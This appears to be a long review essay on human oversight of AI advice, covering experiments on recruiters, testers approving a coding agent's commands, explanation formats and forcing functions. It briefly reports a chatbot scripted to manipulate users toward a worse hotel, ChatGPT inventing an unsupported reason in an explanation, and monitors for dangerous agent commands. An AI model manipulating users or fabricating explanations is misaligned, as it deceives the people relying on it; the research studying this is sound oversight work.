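In most of these experiments, nobody's pay depended on the result, and the watchers had no recommendation to accept or reject. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. For each of 44 job applications, every recruiter judged whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics.

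Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate it was. They practiced on twelve applications with feedback, using the AI for eight. The main results cover the next 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.

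| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who weren't noticeably quicker than recruiters with no AI. The experiment therefore found that a mediocre AI slowed people down, although Dell'Acqua reads the result as support for his model, in which people put in less effort as AI improves. The extra time didn't go into gathering information, because recruiters in every group opened about eight sections of each application.

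The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gave credit for being confident when right. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. He attributes most of the benefit to experienced recruiters, but the estimate for inexperienced recruiters is so imprecise that they may have benefited just as much.

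Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a stronger claim than Dell'Acqua's paper supports. It says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than recruiters with none, but the difference could be due to chance.

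The table also suggests that inattention wasn't these recruiters' main problem. Accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI without reading anything would have made them right 85% of the time, eleven percentage points more than they were, so they lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. With the 75% AI, recruiters spent 30 seconds on each application and did about as well as if they had accepted everything. More effort did not lead to more accuracy, at least on the simple count of right and wrong decisions. People could add little to the AI's judgement in this task, and the result may not apply to tasks where a careful reader can see the error, such as reviewing a command that would delete a database.

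### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested that kind of task in 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with its coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when the tester had already seen 50 or more requests.

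That fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers who got through 50 requests may be those who approve quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. It also doesn't say how many harmless requests the testers blocked, so readers can't tell whether testers who saw the command late had become worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse.

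Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic sells as part of its coding agent, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this comparison, but the gap is too large for modest changes in the design to close. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, testers blocked only six, about 5%, when their overall rate would have predicted about 16. They did worst on the commands where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%.

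The testers' low stakes may partly explain the low catch rate. They weren't working on their own projects, and damage to a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. A developer with a year of work on the machine might check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests in their own work, so real stakes evidently don't make most of them refuse often. The experiment can't show how many dangerous commands those users would catch.

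### After a visible failure

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had a different task. They had to finish a few short functions and hand over working code, and had no stream of requests to approve.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed the programmers how their first three solutions had done. The programmers did not check more often afterwards, but their checks were better targeted, and they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of suggested "a trap in the questions". The improvement may therefore come from feedback, as in Mackworth's experiments, from practice, or from working out what the researchers were testing. Average confidence barely changed,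 from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

In another part of the study, some of the agent's code failed the visible checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that a single success may be enough to undo the effect.

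Only six people contributed to the figure of 1 in 11 (9%), so it is weak support for this idea, which would matter a great deal for reviewers whose AI is nearly always right. The programmers also fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the failure made them alert for a while and the alertness then faded, their catch rate should have returned to roughly 39%. The drop to 9% suggests that chance, or the order of the tasks, played a large part.

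The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished programmers who fixed a defect from those who missed it. One of the better signs was the share of time they spent not typing, which was 62% on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading during that time. An employer who judged reviewers' effort by their keystrokes would rate them lower on the tasks where they succeeded.

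### Differences between people

People who tend to rely on automation (complacency potential), get bored easily (boredom proneness), or are low in conscientiousness would seem poor choices for watching a system that rarely fails. Psychologists have questionnaires for these traits, but Dell'Acqua, Anthropic, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't report scores for any of them, so we can't tell from their results whether selecting reviewers by personality would help.

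*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* supports the idea that some people are better than others at finding rare targets. The programmers' results allow a rough check in a setting closer to AI oversight. If some programmers were reliably careful and others reliably careless, the careful ones should have caught both of their silent defects and the careless ones neither. Of the 35 programmers with results for both defects, six caught both, sixteen caught one and thirteen caught neither. If everyone had had the same chance of success in each round, the expected numbers would be about five, eighteen and twelve. The results are close enough to these that lasting differences between programmers may not have mattered much. But 35 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and self-rated skill in the programming language did predict success.

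Asking people how careful they are doesn't seem to help with selection either. Programmers rated themselves as more thorough when they were being more careful than usual, but those who consistently gave themselves high ratings did not spend noticeably longer or test more than those who gave themselves low ones. Neither frequent use of AI agents nor gender made a difference to how many defects people fixed.

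### Unwilling, unable or elsewhere

Low motivation could explain many of these misses, but most of the researchers measured only what people detected or how long they took. Anthropic's testers may have approved the dangerous command because they didn't care, had stopped reading, or read it and didn't see the danger, and researchers can't tell which from the approval alone.

Some of the experiments rule out at least one of these causes. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants could detect failures when they had nothing else to do, so they didn't lack the ability. Mackworth's watchers recovered after a telephone call, which didn't teach them anything or give them a reason to care. Dewis and colleagues came closest to measuring engagement directly, but people's minds can wander even when they are willing to pay attention.

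The best evidence here that motives matter comes from a study of rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, so the low-prevalence effect responds at least partly to incentives. However, when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence on what people found. The experiment also tested which targets people prioritised, not whether they made an effort at all.

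In an interview, one of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to deserve as much effort. This is close to the calculation in the cost-benefit models, and it's a reasonable attitude to a laboratory exercise. It is also a reason to expect that experiments with invented work will understate how hard people look for failures in their own work.

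Two additions to Anthropic's design would be enough to separate the causes. The researchers could show testers the same command again at the end of the session, on its own, and ask whether it was dangerous. Testers who approved it earlier but recognised it now would have had the skill but not used it. If the researchers also offered half the testers a large bonus for blocking dangerous commands, the difference in these misses between the two halves would show how many came from a lack of motivation.

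## Experiments on the form of the explanation

Researchers can find out whether people read an explanation by hiding an instruction in it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues did this in an online experiment about university students at risk of dropping out, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Participants looked at a table of facts about a student, such as grades, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate. They then saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Everyone judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the AI's prediction. The rest also saw which facts had counted for or against the student, shown in a bar chart, several paragraphs of text or highlighting on the table.

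In the second round of the experiment, the researchers added a hidden request to one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Only the 137 people who had text or bar charts received it. All of them had passed an ordinary attention test, but only 13% followed the request. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The result of the hidden request probably understates how much people read. The request came with the easiest student in the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and nobody had much reason to look further. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden it too well. Someone who did read it might also have refused to give an answer that was plainly wrong. The researchers dropped their initial idea that hardly anyone had taken the work seriously when they found that people who decided quickly were no less accurate.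 Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds.

Reading the explanations may still have been useful, since people probably looked longest at the hardest cases. But it had little chance to improve the results. People's accuracy rose from 66% before they saw the AI's prediction to 72% afterwards, and they would have reached 73% by accepting every prediction without reading the explanations.

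People spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. Compared with people who had no explanation, those with highlighting took 1.9 times as long, those with a bar chart 3.2 times and those with text 4.0 times. Much of this difference comes from the length of the explanations. The baseline in the researchers' statistical model was about four seconds, so people with text took roughly 16 seconds. The sample text is about 270 words long, which takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed. People with text may well have read the smallest share of their explanation, even though they looked at it longest.

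Looking longer did not help people tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, people shown text or bar charts were much more likely to change their answer than people shown no explanation. With text, people who had no previous experience of AI changed their answer in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong. More experienced people changed their answer less often with text (51% and 37%), but with bar charts they changed it slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

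These subgroups are small, and the comparison between formats is flawed because the people who had highlighting or no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had scripted the AI's predictions. Even so, an employer who judged explanations by how long people spent on them would have chosen text, which misled beginners most often.

### Mazes in which a mistake is visible

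None of those formats could show that a prediction was wrong, but the explanations in a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues could. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route as a coloured line through the maze, which passed through a wall when the answer was wrong, so they could check the answer by following the line, without solving the maze.

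The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in all. Some people's results count in more than one study.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without the coloured route | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in the two smaller sizes |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Coloured route or written directions | More overreliance with written directions, in medium and large mazes |
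| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How plainly the explanation exposed a mistake, in large mazes | No overreliance when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to have an explanation | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a coloured route than for written directions |

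The first study fits the cost-benefit account. A maze of 10 by 10 squares takes so little effort to solve that the coloured route saves almost none. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, the route saves a lot of effort, and it made people's answers more accurate overall. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, but did not find a clear one.

Written directions listed the same route in words, such as "left, up, right", and readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves. People with these directions overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. This is further evidence that explanations do not always make people more accepting of the AI's answer, though a list of turns is not very persuasive writing.

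In the plainest format, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this format accepted a wrong answer. Each saw about three wrong answers, giving around 45 chances to overrely, so the true rate of overreliance could still be a few per cent.

However, software that can colour the illegal part of a route can already detect that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer instead. The format is more useful when a program can check part of a question but a person has to judge the rest. For the setup script, a trial run on an isolated copy of the system could list in red the files that the script deletes. The developer would then only have to decide whether she wanted them deleted.

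The fourth study allows a rough comparison between better explanations and better pay. In the researchers' statistical models, adding the coloured route had more than twice the effect of raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents. This result is encouraging for designers, but the benefit depends on having a route that exposes the mistake.

In the fifth study, people chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits (ten cents), and one with an explanation, for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until they found the two options about equally attractive. They gave up about 19 more credits, or about two cents, for a coloured route than for written directions. The study is better evidence of which explanation people prefer than of how much they want one.

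In the medium mazes, the coloured route seemed to help people who don't enjoy effortful thinking (those with a low "need for cognition") more than people who do. But the researchers had predicted this pattern for the large mazes and looked for it in the medium ones only after failing to find it in the large ones, so it may be a coincidence.

A maze is also an unusually favourable task. Some participants enjoyed it, every explanation faithfully recorded the AI's route, and a line through a wall was enough to disprove an answer. Fok argues that most tasks offer no such easy check. For example, good exam results are a reason to expect a student to graduate, but they can't prove that the student will.

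### Written reasons for rejecting an idea

Screening applications for funding is a task of this more common kind. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform for entrepreneurs working on social problems. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real entries to the platform's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge met the standard for the next stage. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

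Screeners who had AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which depended on facts. On subjective criteria, where screeners had less to check the rationale against, they followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with one. Experts were no more resistant to the rationales than other screeners.

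The researchers also tracked mouse movements. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if the recommendation came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners may have been more sceptical or may have been looking for reasons to disagree. If they had already made up their minds, getting others to click more would not help them find mistakes.

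Two versions of the research report different effects on decision quality. A conference paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than screeners without it, and they made better decisions. Rationales increased agreement but did not improve quality any further. In a newer version, described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales also led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through.

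In both versions, people agreed with the AI more when it gave reasons, but their decisions were no better. They must have accepted enough additional bad recommendations to cancel out the benefit of the additional good ones. It is less clear whether AI with a rationale is better than no AI. The newer version also relies on a panel's judgement to define which entries were wrongly rejected. The panel may undervalue unusual ideas, and nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

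Making the prose more or less persuasive doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a large experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of varying persuasiveness with an AI's prediction alone, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have worsened response times and made people less able to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

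### Explanations that people would rather not see

Some people skip an explanation because they suspect what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

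Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations. They had a motive to avoid them, because explanations that revealed a penalty for non-White or female borrowers made people more likely to override the AI's recommendation, and following it was the most profitable choice. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, participants with the repayment bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

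The ten-point gap is modest, given that more than half of the participants skipped the explanation. Most of those who skipped it presumably had more ordinary reasons, such as not expecting to learn anything useful.

A second experiment suggests that such expectations are often wrong. The AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason, then found out for free that the borrower had spent it earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was behind the rating, the rating was probably mistaken. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. Only when Chan guided them through the reasoning did it rise, by 23.7%.

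An overseer who knows something the AI doesn't can make the same mistake. She may feel she no longer needs the explanation just when she could use it to check whether her knowledge matters. Designers could avoid this by putting the main reason in the recommendation, for example "high risk, mainly because of a two-year employment gap".

### What a reader can learn in ten seconds

A reviewer reading at an ordinary speed can read about 40 words in ten seconds. The table compares what six formats could offer a reviewer who spends only ten seconds on each.

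| Format | What the reader takes in | What it can expose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prose | The verdict and perhaps one reason | An obviously absurd reason | She accepts more wrong answers |
| Highlighted evidence | One passage or figure, in its original place | A claim that the evidence contradicts | She overlooks whatever the AI overlooked |
| Links to sources | The names of the sources | A missing or disreputable source | She trusts the names and opens nothing |
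| Confidence flag | All of it | Which outputs deserve a longer look | The AI is confident when it is wrong |
| Contrasting options | Two answers and a few words on each | A plausible alternative | Both answers are wrong |
| Critique of the output | One alleged fault | A fault that she would have missed | She takes an absence of criticism as approval |

Most of the evidence on these formats comes from people who had much longer than ten seconds. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims that an AI had judged true or false. For each claim, they had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They could click to open two evidence documents without leaving the page. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, while others also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty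 about it.

People given a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those given an explanation of the uncertainty. Yet the three groups relied on the AI to a similar extent, using wrong verdicts in 36%, 39% and 32% of cases respectively, and these differences could be due to chance. For people with minutes to spare, relying on the explanation in place of some documents seems to have done no harm. A reviewer in a hurry might read only the explanation, and this experiment can't show how well she would do.

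Having the evidence on the same page probably helped. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In one of those studies, overreliance was still lower when answers listed sources, even though few people opened them. The researchers had vetted the sources for accuracy, so the names alone were a fairly good guide. But in ordinary use, a wrong answer can cite a respectable source that doesn't support it.

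*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis on highlights, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, includes the same experiment, so it doesn't add separate evidence about how people check verdicts. It does usefully distinguish plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Readers can't judge faithfulness just by reading the explanation, however long they take, although they can judge plausibility in ten seconds.

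An explanation can also show the evidence and leave out the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with people who rated the factual accuracy of AI answers. Raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Without a verdict to copy, a rater has to form her own view, as she does in designs that ask for her answer first. This is harder to do for the developer and her coding agent, because the command she has to approve is itself the AI's answer.

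Confidence flags are the easiest format to read, and people respond to them even when they don't predict accuracy. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each level. Before adding a flag, a designer should check that the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

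Highlighting can also attract attention without improving judgement. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gendered words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words related to the job. These overrides were no more accurate. A highlighted "she" gives a reader grounds for suspicion but, unlike a line through a wall, doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

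Showing people contrasting options seems to help them choose an answer more than it helps them find the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested help based on the AI's top two answers, on questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from them overriding wrong ones.

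Critiques help a hurried reader in a different way, by directing her to a particular fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Those people were assigned to look for flaws, though, and a reviewer who wants to finish quickly may dismiss a critique that takes effort to check.

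For a reader who spends ten seconds, the best explanation is probably a single piece of evidence, placed beside the AI's claim, that she can compare with it at a glance. A confidence flag is worth adding if it is accurate. An argument for the verdict is the least useful option, since the reader will either skip it or be persuaded by it. None of these experiments limited people to ten seconds, so this ranking is a judgement and could be wrong.

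### One explanation rewritten

The sample text from the experiment on university students shows how much a designer could cut. It concerns student 2309, whom the AI expected to graduate. The first paragraph praises his exam results, and the second suggests that the unemployment rate when he enrolled may have helped him find part-time work. Spillner and colleagues had used ChatGPT to write the text from a list of scores measuring how much each fact counted toward the prediction. The scores contain nothing about part-time work, so ChatGPT must have added that.

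The third paragraph mentions, almost 200 words into the text, that being male slightly lowered his predicted chance of graduating. Explanations are supposed to reveal facts like this, but someone who read for 16 seconds would have stopped long before reaching it.

A version for a low-effort reader could be about 40 words long:

> The AI predicts that this student will graduate, which means no extra support. He passed all five exams in both semesters, and his tuition is paid. The main point against the prediction is that this university was his third choice. Being male counted slightly against him, but the prediction is the same without it.

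The first line gives the practical consequence as well as the prediction, because the reviewer is deciding who gets help. Software should copy the second line from the university's records without passing it through a language model. Then, if the AI misread the record and predicted success for a student who had failed every exam, the first two lines would contradict each other. The third line gives the reviewer a reason to disagree, because she is unlikely to look for one herself.

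The last line addresses avoidance by putting the uncomfortable fact where she can hardly miss it. It also shows whether the fact affected the outcome, since De-Arteaga's participants gained nothing from overriding the AI on suspicion alone. To produce this line, the software would have to rerun the prediction without the student's gender. The result here is invented, and even a real one wouldn't rule out bias, because other facts in the record may be closely related to gender.

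Nobody has tested this shorter version. It leaves out several minor factors, such as his mother's occupation, that a careful reviewer might object to. A link to the full list would keep them available, although few people would open it. The new version also wouldn't help with a student who has an excellent record and drops out anyway, because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

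## Experiments that make reviewers think first

Because reviewers may skip even a forty-word explanation, some designers add a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. The idea is older than today's AI tools. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to catch hasty diagnoses, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, but also a study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors.

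There are four main ways that AI tools try to make reviewers think before accepting advice. For example, a radiologist might use software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. In the first approach, she examines the scan and records a diagnosis, then sees the software's answer and keeps or changes her own. In the second, the software withholds its answer for a fixed time to give her a chance to form her own view. In the third, she sees no advice until she presses a button, and someone who asks for advice presumably wants to read it. In the fourth, she sees the advice immediately but can't continue until she has answered a question about it, such as what assumptions it depends on.

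### Meals and a mistaken AI

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three versions in 2021 with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave good advice on three-quarters of the meals. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

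Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. The table shows how people did on the first choice, which was what ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
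|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Bad advice did a lot of damage, and the forcing designs undid a little under half of it. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other.

Total accuracy hardly changed, though. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. (This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the difference.)

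A loss of that size would matter more with a better AI. Suppose the effects stayed the same and the AI was wrong only 1% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, forcing people to think would turn about two of the ten decisions with bad advice from wrong to right, and about fifty of the others from right to wrong. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a good answer. A deleted database easily meets that condition when the alternative is asking the agent to try again, but most meal choices don't.

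People rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, against 2.64 for advice shown immediately. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. None of the three forcing designs was clearly the most disliked. Across all the designs with AI, people tended to perform best when the advice was bad with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its review screen by staff preference might well pick a worse one.

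### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. In the group who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs cut the share who followed the AI to a wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other group the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, only the first group clearly improved at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, from 2% to 11%, while the second went from 3% to 6%.

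If this pattern is general, reviewers who dislike effortful thinking would benefit least from a push to think, even though they need it most.

The evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, people low in need for cognition chose the right ingredient 26% of the time, up from 9%, which is almost the same gain as among people high in it (8% to 29%). Overreliance fell by 20 points in one half and 13 in the other, a difference too small for groups of this size to show that one half benefited more. People high in need for cognition also followed bad advice more often to begin with, partly because the other half made more mistakes of their own.

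*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two later experiments whose results are consistent with the original claim. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a full one, or a partial one that left people to work out the rest. People high in need for cognition gained more from the explanations. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it further. Hiding part of an explanation therefore seems to be a mistake when the full one makes the answer easy to check.

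### Fitting the help to the person

One response is to vary the help with the situation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. In a first round, 142 participants got a mixture of four kinds of support: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both on request. A computer program then learned from the results which kind to offer, given the participant's need for cognition, what they seemed to know already, and whether the AI was right.

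The researchers tried the program on 316 new people. People whose help was chosen by the program were more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation, whatever their need for cognition. With the program, people high in need for cognition got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. The program also did better in a second experiment with 964 people.

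But the researchers told the program when the AI was wrong, which no employer would know. The program mainly learned to show the AI's advice when it was good and hide it when it was bad. In ordinary use it would have to rely on the AI's confidence, so it would show advice that was confident but wrong. The improvement also did not come from tailoring help to personality, since the kinds of help that were best for accuracy did not differ significantly between people high and low in need for cognition.

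In the first round, when people had to request the AI's advice, those high in need for cognition did so more than twice as often as the rest. A reviewer who never asks can't over-rely on the advice, but she also misses it when it's good. A "show explanation" button on an approval screen would probably also serve mostly people who were already inclined to read.

### Questions about a plan

Having reviewers answer first is awkward when they are reviewing an AI's plan, so the natural alternative is to ask them about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Each task came with an AI's plan and the draft the AI had written from it. The researchers had put an error in three of the plans, such as a missing essential step.

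One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in it, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just pressed "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers scored the feedback by whether it correctly identified an error or the lack of one.

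Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most. It did significantly better than the question about failure but not significantly better than the "Proceed" button, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to add a question at all.

The second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the question about assumptions cuts the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question. People also do better on the tasks with errors, although the raw scores show them doing worse. The researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, which would explain both reversals. If so, the question about assumptions did improve accuracy compared with no question. Until someone checks the coding, the experiment is weak support for either view.

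People who had to answer both questions rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one, but they weren't significantly more accurate.

Requiring people to reply to a warning also failed to help in *AI Watchdog* (2026). The 150 participants planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by steering them towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People who got no warning followed 72% of the chatbot's recommendations. People who saw a warning they could dismiss at the moment of manipulation followed 54%. When the warning required a written reply, people followed 63%, which is not clearly different from either figure. People warned before the conversation followed about 60%, with or without a writing exercise.

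Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm from requiring a reply. The trip was imaginary and nobody paid for the hotel, which may have made people less careful than usual. Still, a brief warning at the right time did more than the more demanding versions, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested answering first in medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, they asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to judge whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer, saw the verdict, and could then change their answer.

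The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but that test doesn't cover the gap in the last block, which could be due to chance with 24 people in each group. Over all 40 recordings, the groups did about equally well. The trial therefore gives no sign that answering first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

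The physicians who answered first lost confidence in their first answers, although those answers stayed about as accurate throughout. From the second block on, their revisions made their results worse. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had deteriorated. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed some.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then the AI alone is right in 19.2% of cases (0.96 × 0.20), and the physician alone is right in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). So when they disagree, the AI is right six times out of seven. Answering first ensures that the physician has an opinion, but it gives her no reason to prefer it to the AI's.

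She lacked current information about the AI's accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect this kind of failure, using tools that monitor many cases at once. Physicians could also use better help when they disagree with the AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) criticises existing forcing designs because they explain only the machine's choice, so a person with a different diagnosis has to assess their own diagnosis without help.

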